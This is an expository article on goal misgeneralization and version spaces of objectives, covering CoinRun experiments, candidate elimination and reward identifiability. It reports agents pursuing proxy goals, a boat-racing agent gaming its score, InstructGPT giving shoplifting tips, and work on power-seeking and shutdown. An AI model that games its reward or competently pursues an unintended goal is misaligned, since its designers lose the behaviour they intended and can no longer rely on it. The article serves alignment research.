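# Version spaces of objectives: the goals that fit a training distribution and where they diverge

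## Background: goals, rewards and what training leaves open

A version space of objectives is the set of goals that fit what an AI system experienced in training. The set usually has more than one member, because training covers only some of the situations that can arise, and goals that agree on all the training situations may disagree on the rest. The problem is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions and receives numbers for the results.

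### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step, the agent is in a *state* $s$, which describes its world at that moment, and takes an *action* $a$, after which the world moves to a new state $s'$. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number $R(s,a,s')$ to each transition. Researchers also call $R$ a *goal* or an *objective* because it defines what counts as doing well. A goal in this sense is a scoring rule, and its definition does not depend on whether the agent has anything like a wish.

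Reward that comes late counts for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, and the *discounted return* of a policy is the expected sum of what remains:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for a *level*, one concrete environment out of a family, such as one maze layout among the many that a generator can produce. An *optimal policy* for a goal on a level is a policy whose return no other policy beats; there may be several. *Regret* is the shortfall of a policy against the best one:

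$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose a level holds a coin worth 10, nothing else earns reward, and $\gamma=0.999$. If the quickest safe route takes the coin at step 100, the best possible return is $10\times0.999^{100}$, or about 9.05. A policy that takes the coin at step 200 has a return of 8.19 and a regret of 0.86. A policy that never takes the coin has a return of zero and a regret of 9.05.

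Training draws its levels from a probability distribution, the *training distribution* $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$, and the standard method looks for the policy with the highest average return over it. (The notation is from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.) The *support* of the distribution is the set of levels it can produce, which for a finite family means the levels with a probability above zero. Most of the trouble comes from levels outside the support, which contribute nothing to the average, so a policy can do anything on them without losing training reward.

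### The CoinRun experiment

Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. Each level is generated from a seed number, so there are practically unlimited new levels.

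Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the game for 200 million steps. The coin was in its usual place, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin lay at a random but reachable spot. It still got past the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, sometimes hitting the coin by accident but often missing it and carrying on to the wall. To the group's knowledge, this was the first experimental demonstration of such a failure. They described it as a failure of "objective robustness". The revised 2022 version by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adopted the term now in use, "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed.

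Counting coins is a poor measure of this failure, because a character that runs right will reach many coins whether or not it is seeking them. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, they therefore included a baseline that chose at random among moves and jumps to the right. Their standard agent took the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and the baseline took it in 55.50%. An agent they had trained to go for the coin took it in only 71.70%. The 3.63-point gap between the standard agent and the baseline is probably too large to be chance over so many levels, but it need not mean that the agent was drawn to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and they show the agent jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong's company was presenting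 its own solution to the problem, which is some reason to want independent evidence of how severe the problem was.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. As a control, they also made the coin invisible, and the agent earned nearly the same reward as before. If the sight of the coin had attracted the agent at all strongly, hiding it should have lowered the agent's reward.

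Koch and colleagues also tested how persistent the failure was. They trained more agents in a game that put the coin at a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, then tested them all with the coin always at random. They counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it missed the coin and went to the end. The misses fell as the share of random coins rose, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues summarize the result as showing that 2% was enough to prevent the failure. That was the smallest nonzero share anyone had tested at the time. Later work in other games tests shares as low as 0.001% and finds that very small shares can fail to prevent it. Shah and colleagues instead varied how widely the coin's position was spread. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

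### Two goals, one reward

The designers wanted the CoinRun agent to take the coin, and the reward was correct throughout training because taking the coin earned the points. Two possible goals are $R_{\text{coin}}$, under which the agent scores when it first touches the coin, and $R_{\text{end}}$, under which it scores when it first reaches the right-hand end. Armstrong and colleagues treat the two as the same function on every training level, because reaching the end there means getting the coin. Every policy therefore has the same return and the same regret under both. A bigger network or a billion more steps on such levels would not help the agent tell the goals apart, because the rewards are identical.

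If the coin is moved to the middle of the level, a policy that avoids the coin and runs quickly to the wall can have zero regret under $R_{\text{end}}$ and the largest possible regret under $R_{\text{coin}}$.

The agent is not at fault for running right, because it could not have known that the coin was the goal, but the engineering problem remains. Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when training never separated it from the end of the level. They see this as the difficulty, since the designers know which goal they meant and the training data don't contain that information. They add that complex environments are likely to be full of proxies that track the reward in training and stop tracking it later.

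### Wrong reward, incompetence and wrong goal

Two other failures look similar. The more famous is a badly specified reward. In the standard case, described by OpenAI, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets raised the score. It found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and rammed other boats, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the course.

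The boat agent scored very well on its training reward, and the people who chose that reward were at fault. The CoinRun agent scores badly on its training reward as soon as the coin moves. Koch and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the two failures: unwanted behaviour scores highly when the reward is misspecified and poorly when the goal has misgeneralized. Correcting the reward function would have helped the boat agent, but the CoinRun reward was already correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that governments commissioned, makes the same distinction and uses the coin as its example of a misgeneralized goal.

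Plain incompetence also differs in that the agent's skills themselves fail, as they did when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the CoinRun agent's view. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order that changed from episode to episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and received repeated penalties, although it could observe its own past reward.

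An agent that stands still or wanders at random in that world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent that followed the bad guide did far worse because it was skilled at following. Safety researchers treat incompetence and the competent pursuit of a wrong goal separately, mainly because incompetence tends to limit the damage an agent does.

A wrong reward can be hard to tell from a wrong goal outside games. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. Shah and colleagues suspect that the tuning data held few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" fit the data about equally well. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and if they would have preferred the shoplifting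 tips, the reward was wrong. Classifying the case requires knowing what the reward would have been in a situation that training seldom or never produced, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

### The set of goals that training permits

The CoinRun experiments involve more than the two goals discussed so far. The agent has an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then ran the agent on levels where it could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times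 it got there.

The critic, then, behaves as if the goal were to reach the wall, and the actor as if it were to move right. Neither matches the goal of taking the coin. When the coin is beside an ordinary wall, all three goals lead to much the same behavior, as many others surely would.

One can study the set of all goals that fit the training data, rather than ask which of them the agent "really" learned. Shah and colleagues do this for a toy flight-booking assistant, drawing the whole set as a region in a diagram. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the relation between goals in such a set "goal-environment ambiguity", meaning that two objectives have the same optimal policies on every training distribution.

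Designers have some control over how many goals fit the training distribution. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a few levels, or letting it land in a slightly wider strip, made "reach the end" a losing goal on some training levels. Where these goals diverge depends on which ones we compare. Moving the coin separates reaching the coin from reaching the wall, but to separate reaching the wall from moving right, Koch and colleagues had to build a wall that the agent could run through.

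The training reward cannot determine which member the agent acts on, because by construction it is the same for all of them. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to the learner's inductive biases, which are its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, and to accidents such as the random numbers a network starts with. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes, each to reach an object of a given colour and shape, or first one such object and then another. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in new mazes, where nothing in training had fixed how an agent should choose. When they gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for about 90% of unseen pairs. The agents had stable preferences, which generally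 depended more on an object's shape than on its colour.

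## Version spaces and the candidate elimination algorithm

Researchers in concept learning began treating all the answers that fit the data as one set well before anyone applied the idea to goals. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced this set, called the version space, in a 1977 conference paper and developed it in a 1979 doctoral thesis and a 1982 article. In concept learning, a program receives examples labeled as belonging or not belonging to a category and has to work out the category. Most such programs return one answer, but Mitchell's keeps track of every answer that fits the examples without listing them all.

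### Outcomes, labels and hypotheses

An *instance* is an item that may or may not belong to the category. A *concept* is a function that assigns 1 to the instances in the category and 0 to all others, and the *target concept* $c$ is the concept the teacher uses to label instances. A training example pairs an instance $x$ with its label $c(x)$, and is positive if the label is 1 and negative if it is 0. The learner searches a hypothesis class $H$, which contains every concept it can represent, for a hypothesis that matches $c$.

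Rewards fit this scheme if the instances are the outcomes an agent can bring about and the label records whether reward followed. Each hypothesis is then a simple goal that assigns a reward of 1 to some outcomes and 0 to the others. Suppose every outcome has an object (coin, gem or key), a place (end, middle or start) and a colour (yellow or red), which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible outcomes. Suppose also that every hypothesis is a conjunction that, for each attribute, either requires one value or accepts any. The hypothesis (coin, any, any), or "coin" for short, assigns a reward of 1 to every coin, while (coin, end, any) does so only for coins at the end.

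Counting "any", there are four possible entries for the object, four for the place and three for the colour, which gives 48 hypotheses. One more, "nothing", rewards no outcome, so $H$ has 49 members. Mitchell (1997), in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, counts hypotheses the same way in a larger problem, where a program predicts from six attributes, such as sky and wind, whether a friend will enjoy a water sport that day. There are 96 possible days and 973 hypotheses, of which 6 remain after four examples.

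### The order from specific to general

A hypothesis *covers* an instance if it assigns 1 to it. Hypothesis $h_j$ is at least as general as $h_k$, written $h_j \ge_g h_k$, if $h_j$ covers everything that $h_k$ covers:

$$h_j \ge_g h_k \iff (\forall x)\,[\,h_k(x)=1 \Rightarrow h_j(x)=1\,]$$

"Coin" is more general than "coin at the end". But "coin" and "end" are not comparable, because only "coin" covers a coin at the start and only "end" covers a key at the end. An order that leaves some pairs unranked is called a *partial order*. This order depends only on what the hypotheses cover, so it is fixed before the learner sees any rewards.

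A hypothesis is consistent with a set of examples $D$ if $h(x)=c(x)$ for every example in $D$. The version space is the set of all such hypotheses:

$$VS_{H,D}=\{h\in H : h(x)=c(x)\ \text{for every}\ (x,c(x))\in D\}$$

With 49 hypotheses, one can find the version space by listing them all and crossing out each one that misclassifies an example. The method works for any finite class, but the list soon becomes too long to write as the class grows.

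### Why the two boundaries determine the whole set

Mitchell's way round the long list is to store only the edges of the version space. The *specific boundary* $S$ contains the consistent hypotheses that have no more specific consistent hypothesis below them. The *general boundary* $G$ contains those that have no more general consistent hypothesis above them. The *version space representation theorem* states that the version space is exactly what lies between the two, edges included:

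$$VS_{H,D}=\{h\in H : (\exists s\in S)(\exists g\in G)\ \ g\ge_g h\ge_g s\}$$

The first half of the proof shows that any hypothesis $h$ between some $s$ in $S$ and some $g$ in $G$ is consistent. Since $s$ is consistent, it covers every positive example, and $h$ covers everything $s$ covers, so $h$ also covers every positive example. Since $g$ is consistent, it covers no negative example, and $h$ covers only what $g$ covers, so $h$ covers no negative example either.

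Mitchell leaves the other half of the proof, that every consistent $h$ lies between a member of $S$ and a member of $G$, as an exercise. If $h$ is not in $G$, some consistent hypothesis is strictly more general than $h$. If that one is not in $G$, another is strictly more general still, and so on. Each hypothesis in this sequence is strictly more general than the last, so none repeats, and in a finite class the sequence must end. It can end only at a member of $G$, which is then at least as general as $h$. The same argument with more specific hypotheses gives a member of $S$ that is at least as specific as $h$.

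In an infinite class, the search for a more specific or more general consistent hypothesis may never end. For example, if the hypotheses are open intervals $a<x<b$ on the number line, any interval that contains the positive examples contains a slightly narrower one that also does. There is then no most specific consistent interval, so $S$ is empty even though the version space is not. Including the endpoints fixes this case. To rule out such cases in general, the theorem assumes that $S$ and $G$ are well defined.

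### The algorithm, one outcome at a time

Candidate elimination starts with $S$ = {nothing} and $G$ = {anything}, which enclose the whole class, and adjusts the boundaries after each example. For a positive example, it does the following:

1. Remove from $G$ every hypothesis that does not cover the example.
2. Replace each member of $S$ that does not cover the example with its smallest generalizations that do, keeping only those that some member of $G$ still equals or exceeds in generality.
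3. Remove from $S$ any hypothesis that is more general than another member of $S$.

For a negative example, the two boundaries change places:

1. Remove from $S$ every hypothesis that covers the example.
2. Replace each member of $G$ that covers the example with its smallest specializations that do not, keeping only those that are at least as general as some member of $S$.
3. Remove from $G$ any hypothesis that is more specific than another member of $G$.

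Suppose the agent first takes a yellow coin at the end and receives reward. "Anything" covers this outcome, so $G$ stays as it is. "Nothing" does not cover it, and the smallest generalization that does is (coin, end, yellow), which rewards only this outcome. Every consistent hypothesis has either the value just seen or "any" for each attribute, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses.

Next, the agent takes a red gem in the middle and receives nothing. $S$ does not cover the gem and needs no change, but "anything" covers it and must be removed. The smallest change that excludes the gem is to require one value it lacks: "coin", "key", "end", "start" or "yellow". "Key" and "start" fail because they do not cover the yellow coin at the end. The algorithm checks this by comparing them with $S$, without going back to the earlier outcome, because anything at least as general as a member of $S$ covers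 all the positive examples so far. This leaves "coin", "end" and "yellow" in $G$. The version space loses only "anything" and now contains 7 hypotheses.

Finally, the agent takes a red coin at the end and receives reward. "Yellow" does not cover this outcome, so the algorithm removes it from $G$. It cannot be revised instead, because a narrower version would still exclude the red coin, and the only broader hypothesis, "anything", would also reward the red gem. In $S$, the algorithm generalizes (coin, end, yellow) to (coin, end, any).

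| Outcome | Reward | $S$ | $G$ | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | nothing | anything | 49 |
| coin, end, yellow | yes | (coin, end, yellow) | anything | 8 |
| gem, middle, red | no | (coin, end, yellow) | "coin"; "end"; "yellow" | 7 |
| coin, end, red | yes | (coin, end, any) | "coin"; "end" | 3 |

The three surviving hypotheses are "coin", "end" and "coin at the end". Two of them are simplified versions of the CoinRun goals. The red coin showed that colour does not matter, but the coin and the end were either both present or both absent in all three outcomes, so these outcomes could not distinguish the three hypotheses. They disagree only about coins that are not at the end and other objects that are.

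### What the boundaries record

The order of the examples doesn't affect the final version space, which depends only on which examples are included. If the three outcomes arrive in reverse, the red coin leaves 8 hypotheses, the red gem leaves 6 rather than the 7 it left in the original order (it now eliminates "red" as well as "anything"), and the yellow coin leaves the same 3. The order does affect the intermediate boundaries and the work of maintaining them. If the agent had seen the gem first, 41 hypotheses would have remained after that example, five of them in $G$.

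$S$ and $G$ also show how much is still unknown. While they differ, at least two hypotheses fit the data. When they converge to a single hypothesis, that hypothesis is the target concept, provided that the labels are right and $H$ contains the target. Find-S, a simpler algorithm that Mitchell describes, does not provide this information. It keeps one most specific hypothesis, generalizes it when a positive example requires this, and ignores negative examples. After the three outcomes above, it would return "coin at the end", which is consistent with all three, but it would not show that two other hypotheses are also consistent.

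If the learner can choose its own tests, the size of the version space also gives a rough idea of how many it needs. The best test is an instance that half of the remaining hypotheses cover, because either answer eliminates half of them. If such a test is always available, $\lceil\log_2|VS|\rceil$ tests are enough, which is 2 tests for 3 hypotheses and 6 for 49.

The figure for 49 is far too optimistic, though. Each of the 18 outcomes is covered by only 8 of the 49 hypotheses, so the first test cannot split them anywhere near evenly. In the worst case the learner has to try all 18 outcomes, because if none has been rewarded so far, any untried outcome could still be the only rewarded one. A first reward eliminates 41 hypotheses, while a first outcome without reward eliminates only 8.

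### Boundaries that grow too large

The boundary $G$ can be so large that storing only the boundaries saves little. Suppose instances have 40 yes-or-no attributes, arranged in 20 pairs. One positive example has "yes" for every attribute. Each of 20 negative examples has "no" for both attributes of a different pair and "yes" for everything else. To reject a negative example, a conjunction has to require "yes" for at least one attribute of that example's pair. The most general consistent hypotheses therefore require "yes" for exactly one attribute from each pair. After these 21 examples, $G$ has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, members, while $S$ has had one member throughout.

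In *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, Haussler (1989) restates the general result he had proved the year before, that even for simple conjunctions, $G$ can grow exponentially with the number of examples if there are many attributes. For these conjunctions, a learner can quickly find one consistent hypothesis by computing $S$ from the positive examples and checking that it covers none of the negative ones. This method does not extend to scenes with two objects, where a hypothesis might be "one object is red and the other is large". Haussler shows that both boundaries can grow exponentially for such scenes. Merely deciding whether any hypothesis fits the data is NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

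*Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) shows that $G$ is often unnecessary. It keeps $S$ and replaces $G$ with a list of the negative examples. A hypothesis belongs to the version space if and only if it is at least as general as some member of $S$ and covers nothing on the list. In the example with 40 attributes, a list of 20 entries replaces the million hypotheses in $G$. For conjunctions over attributes of this kind, the worst-case running time is polynomial in the amount of data.

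Hirsh et al. (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, dropped both boundaries. They showed that version-space learning is equivalent to the *consistency problem*, the question of whether any hypothesis in the class fits a given set of examples. To check whether all the remaining hypotheses assign reward to a new outcome, one adds that outcome to the data with the label "no reward" and searches for a consistent hypothesis. If there is none, every member of the version space assigns reward to the outcome. This makes it possible to reason about version spaces whose boundaries are infinite or do not exist, although the search may be slow, as it is with Haussler's two-object scenes.

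### One wrong label

So far every label has been correct. Suppose instead that the true goal is "coin" and that, after the yellow coin and the red gem, a fault in the reward signal withholds the reward for the red coin at the end. The algorithm eliminates every hypothesis that covers this red coin, including the true one. The four that remain all require yellow: "yellow", "yellow coin", "yellow object at the end" and "yellow coin at the end". The version space has shrunk from 7 hypotheses to 4 but is not empty, so the error is not yet detectable. It shows only when the agent takes a red coin at the start and the signal, now working, delivers the reward. None of the four hypotheses covers a red coin, so the version space becomes empty.

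One wrong label immediately removes the true hypothesis from the version space. The error shows only if later data leaves the version space empty, which may never happen if the later outcomes agree with the surviving hypotheses. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, warns that a single misclassified example can throw off the whole system.

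An empty version space can result from wrong labels, but it can also arise from correct labels if the target lies outside the hypothesis class. In Mitchell's example, a friend enjoys the sport on sunny or cloudy days. No conjunction can express "sunny or cloudy", so three correctly labelled examples (a sunny day, a cloudy day and a rainy day, alike in every other respect) are enough to eliminate all 973 hypotheses. A designer who rewarded coins and gems but not keys would likewise eliminate every hypothesis in the class of 49. Allowing every possible set of outcomes as a hypothesis would prevent this, but the learner could not then predict anything it has not seen.

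One remedy for bad labels is to allow some mistakes. Mitchell's 1979 thesis includes a version of the algorithm that tolerates a fixed number of misclassified examples. With one mistake allowed, the four outcomes above leave nine hypotheses: "coin", the four that require yellow, and four that require the start. The set again includes the true goal, "coin". With correct labels and no mistakes allowed, the same four outcomes would have left only "coin".

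Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, gives each piece of information its own version space and then intersects them, a method he calls *incremental version-space merging*. Of the 49 hypotheses, 8 are consistent with the rewarded yellow coin, 41 with the unrewarded red gem and 8 with the rewarded red coin. Three hypotheses are in all three sets, the same 3 that candidate elimination finds. Merging has no advantage with strict sets like these, but it works with any set that boundaries can represent. The learner can therefore use a looser set for doubtful evidence, or add a set that comes from background knowledge instead of an example.

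The looser sets work best for measurement errors. Hirsh's *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* allows bad instances if a small change to each one's description would make it good, and the learner keeps hypotheses that miss an example by only that small amount. Suppose place is a distance from 0 to 100, coins beyond 95 earn reward, and the instrument can be off by half a unit. A coin at 95.2 earns its reward, but the instrument reads 94.9. A strict test would eliminate the true rule. Hirsh's test keeps it, since a position just beyond 95 is within half a unit of the reading. The test doesn't help with the coin whose reward the faulty signal withheld, because no small correction to its position would explain the missing reward. Forgiving a fixed number of mistakes covers that case, but someone has to choose the number in advance, and the true rule is eliminated if it is too low,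 while the set stays large if it is too high.

With enough data, a learner can tolerate a few errors without losing much accuracy. Haussler shows that for a reasonably large random sample, any conjunctive hypothesis that agrees with all but a small fraction of the examples is, with high probability, seldom wrong on new examples from the same distribution. This guarantee is less useful for goals, because the examples that separate the intended goal from a proxy may be the small fraction that the learner is allowed to get wrong. When Koch and colleagues put the coin at a random place in 2% of CoinRun levels, "reach the end" gave the wrong reward on at most 2% of them. A learner that tolerated errors on 3% of levels would have kept that goal in its version space.

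## What it means for a goal to be consistent with training

Candidate elimination keeps a hypothesis if it labels every example correctly. Goals allow other tests, because a goal matters only through the behaviour that is best for it. Two goals can assign different values to the same events and still favour the same actions. Researchers use at least four tests of consistency, and each can leave a different version space after the same training.

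### Four tests in a hall with three doors

An agent stands in a hall with a red, a blue and a green door. It opens one door, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Every training level has a coin behind the red door and another behind the blue door, but nothing behind the green one. The intended goal gives 1 for finding a coin, so its rewards for the red, blue and green doors are (1, 1, 0). Opening the red door, opening the blue door and choosing between the two at random are all optimal. Suppose the trained agent always opens the red door.

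The *equal-rewards test* is the closest to a check on labels. A goal $\tilde R$ passes if it gives the same reward as the intended goal $R$ for everything that can happen in training:

$$\tilde R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')\quad\text{for every transition }(s,a,s')\text{ possible in a training level}$$

The goal "open the red or the blue door" is consistent with training, because its rewards are also (1, 1, 0). It is related to the coin goal in the same way that $R_{\text{end}}$ is related to $R_{\text{coin}}$ in CoinRun.

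The *same-optima test* ignores the numbers and compares the best policies. It is the goal-environment ambiguity of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which holds between two goals when

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\Lambda)=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)\quad\text{for every training distribution }\Lambda$$

In the hall, a goal is consistent with training if it gives equal rewards for the red and blue doors and a smaller one for the green door. For example, (2, 2, 0) and (5, 5, 4), with rewards listed in the order red, blue, green, are both consistent.

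The *agent test* brings in the policy that training produced. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as the goals for which the trained agent takes a best action in every state visited during training. Write $\hat\pi$ for the agent's policy, $S_{\text{train}}$ for the visited states, and $Q^{\tilde R}(s,a)$ for the highest expected return still within reach after action $a$ in state $s$. The set is then

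$$G_T=\{\tilde R:\ \hat\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a Q^{\tilde R}(s,a)\ \text{for every }s\in S_{\text{train}}\}$$

The *one-way test* comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who apply it to one level $\theta$ at a time. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

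The two goals play different roles because the group wants to know whether training discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy. Training on a non-distinguishing level never does, since an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also earns the full reward. The group lets the policy see which level it is on, so a policy is optimal over a distribution exactly when it is optimal on every level in the support. One can therefore run the same-optima test level by level too.

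With an agent that always opens the red door, seven candidate goals fare as follows:

| Goal | Rewards (red, blue, green) | Equal rewards | Same optima | Agent test | One-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red or blue door | 1, 1, 0 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| coin, counted double | 2, 2, 0 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| red door | 1, 0, 0 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| blue door | 0, 1, 0 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
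| any door | 1, 1, 1 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| any door but blue | 1, 0, 1 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| green door | 0, 0, 1 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

### Which test implies which

A goal that passes the equal-rewards test also passes the same-optima test. If the rewards match on every possible transition, every policy has the same return under both goals, so the same policies are optimal. A goal that passes the same-optima test also passes the one-way test, because each of two equal sets contains the other. It also passes the agent test if the agent is optimal for the intended goal. If training stopped early and left an agent that opened the green door, the training-compatible set would include "green door" but not the intended goal.

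The converse of each of these implications is false. "Any door" passes only the agent test, and it passes because every policy is optimal for a constant reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single experiment can therefore rule out a constant reward. An algorithm guaranteed to identify constant rewards would misclassify some agents that have preferences.

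"Red door" and "blue door" each break a tie that the intended goal leaves open. Both pass the one-way test, but the trained agent chose red, so "blue door" fails the agent test. Amin and Singh describe a similar tie on a grid. An agent that takes a shortest path to a square $x$ may have a reward only for $x$, or it may also have a smaller reward for another square $y$. In the second case, it picks a shortest path through $y$ whenever there is one.

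When the intended goal has only one optimal course of action, the same-optima and one-way tests agree. The agent test still accepts more goals, because it always accepts the constant goals.

The equal-rewards test is strong only because it covers every *possible* transition. Suppose training had visited only the room behind the red door. The goal (1, 0, 5) would match the intended reward on everything visited, yet its best policy is to open the green door, and it fails the other three tests. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much the reward function can vary when an observer sees only the states that an optimal agent visits, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Rewards elsewhere can vary greatly, but the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to offset them so that leaving does not become the best choice.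 For example, a reward of 5 behind the green door would need a penalty of more than 4 at the door, ignoring the discount.

In proving a theorem about shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar argue that permuting the rewards of unvisited states always gives a reward function in the training-compatible set. This is true when the agent cannot get from a visited state to an unvisited one. CoinRun comes close to meeting this condition, since nothing the agent does in a training level moves the coin. The claim is false in the hall, where a single swap can put a large reward behind the green door. Their stated assumption rules out only getting from the new situation back to the training states, so their argument needs one more condition.

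### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

The agent test is older than the study of misgeneralized goals. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program tries to infer an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. They called the size of this set "degeneracy" and proposed picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. Later researchers often keep the whole set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls it the *feasible set* and describes it as all the objectives the expert may be optimizing. Even exact knowledge of the expert's policy does not reduce the set to one objective. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect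 this because people can have several reasons for doing the same thing.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies as it was. A less obvious change is *potential-based shaping*, which adds to each reward the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential:

$$\tilde R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

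Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that this never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is that the added terms cancel along any path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first enters once with a plus and once with a minus. All that remains is the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. (If an episode can end, $\Phi$ must be zero in the final state.)

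An agent starts on square 0 of a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 3. A coin worth 10 lies on square 3 and ends the episode, and $\gamma=0.9$. Let $\Phi$ be the number of the square, except on square 3, where it is 0. With shaping, the agent receives 0.9 for moving from square 0 to square 1, 0.8 for moving to square 2, and 8 for the coin. Walking straight to the coin returns $0.9+0.9\times0.8+0.81\times8=8.1$ with shaping and $0.81\times10=8.1$ without it. If the agent goes to square 1, steps back once and then walks to the coin, it receives $-1$ for the step back with shaping, but its return is 6.56 under either goal.

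Not every bonus has this property. Suppose the designer adds 4 for every step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. Walking straight to the coin returns 18.94, but stepping back and forth between squares 0 and 1 forever returns $4/(1-0.81)$, or about 21.05. Ng, Harada and Russell trace well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than potential-based shaping or positive rescaling can make the agent's behaviour suboptimal in some environment.

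Shaping can also make an empty goal look like a real one. If the coin in the corridor is worth nothing and $\Phi$ is as before, the agent gets 0.9 for the first step to the right, 0.8 for the second, and −2 for the third. These rewards seem to favor square 2, but the penalty for stepping back is exactly large enough that every policy has a return of 0. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a reward *trivial* if all policies do equally well under it, and they note that some trivial rewards are not constant.

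The distance between two reward functions is also a poor guide to whether they rank policies alike. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function and a large positive multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies alike, while a tiny positive multiple and its negative are close together and rank them in opposite orders. They also restate their earlier result that two goals rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if positive rescaling, shaping and *S'-redistribution* can turn one into the other. S'-redistribution changes the rewards for particular next states while keeping the expected reward of each action the same.

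### When the differences matter

Rescaling and shaping preserve the optimal policies in any environment with the same discount factor, but S'-redistribution is guaranteed to do so only if the transition probabilities also stay the same. Suppose an agent can either take a silver ring or open a chest that holds a coin half the time and a gem half the time. One goal gives 1 for the coin and 0 for the gem, another gives 0 for the coin and 1 for the gem, and both give 0.4 for the ring. The chest is worth 0.5 on average under either goal, so the goals pass the same-optima test and rank every policy alike. If the agent moves to an environment where only one chest in ten holds a coin and the rest hold gems, the chest is worth 0.1 under the coin goal and 0.9 under the gem goal. Taking the ring is then optimal under the coin goal, while opening the chest is still optimal under the gem goal.

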